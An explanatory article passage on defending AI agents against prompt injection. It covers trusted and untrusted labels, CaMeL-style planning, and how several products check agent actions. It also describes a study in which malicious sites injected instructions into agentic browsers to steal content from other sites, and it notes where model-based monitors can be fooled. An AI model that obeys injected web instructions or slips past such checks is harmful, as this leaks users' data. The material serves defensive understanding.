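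These tasks suit PRUDENTIA unusually well because they are all data-independent. The user only asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the planner never has to read what strangers have written. The researchers also knew which parts of each page users could edit, and they marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and buttons and text boxes as trusted. An agent that browses the open web would need similar labels for every site it visits.

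### What products enforced by late 2026

McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM design. The companies' documentation shows that some products already used parts of these designs or have since added them, mostly as experiments.

| Product | What it checks | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels, before each tool call | Experimental and off by default | Tools the developer forgot to label |
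| GitHub Copilot CLI | Labels, before calls to some GitHub tools | Experimental and off by default | Other GitHub tools and all other MCP servers |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Who wrote or approved the content, before the agent reads it | On by default for public repositories | Doesn't use privacy labels to block leaks |
| Chrome's browser agent | Which sites the agent may use, and whether each action fits the user's goal | Built into the agent | The second check depends on a model |
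| Claude Code | Whether an action looks dangerous, according to a classifier | On by default for most individual and team plans | The check depends on a model |

Chrome's agent comes closest to applying these ideas in a mass-market product. Google says a separate model checks the agent's actions and never receives untrusted content. Google Cloud says CaMeL partly inspired this model, which receives only metadata about each proposed action. A malicious page therefore can't give the model instructions directly, but the model can still wrongly approve an action that looks reasonable.

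Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. Like an allowlist, this limit fails if the attacker can collect data from a permitted site.

Browsers normally follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's content. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study from the University of Washington, found that seven browsers with built-in agents handled this boundary very differently. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that successfully injected instructions could make the agent steal content from other sites. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack on ChatGPT Atlas.

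Claude Code's classifier now checks where data is going as well as the command itself. Before the agent uploads code, for example, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This has the same aim as information flow control, but a model applies the rule.

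Unlike CaMeL, none of the products in the table fixes its whole plan before reading untrusted text. Microsoft's Agent Framework comes closest, because it hides untrusted results from the main model by default once a developer turns on its security features. But the main model still chooses each step as it goes.
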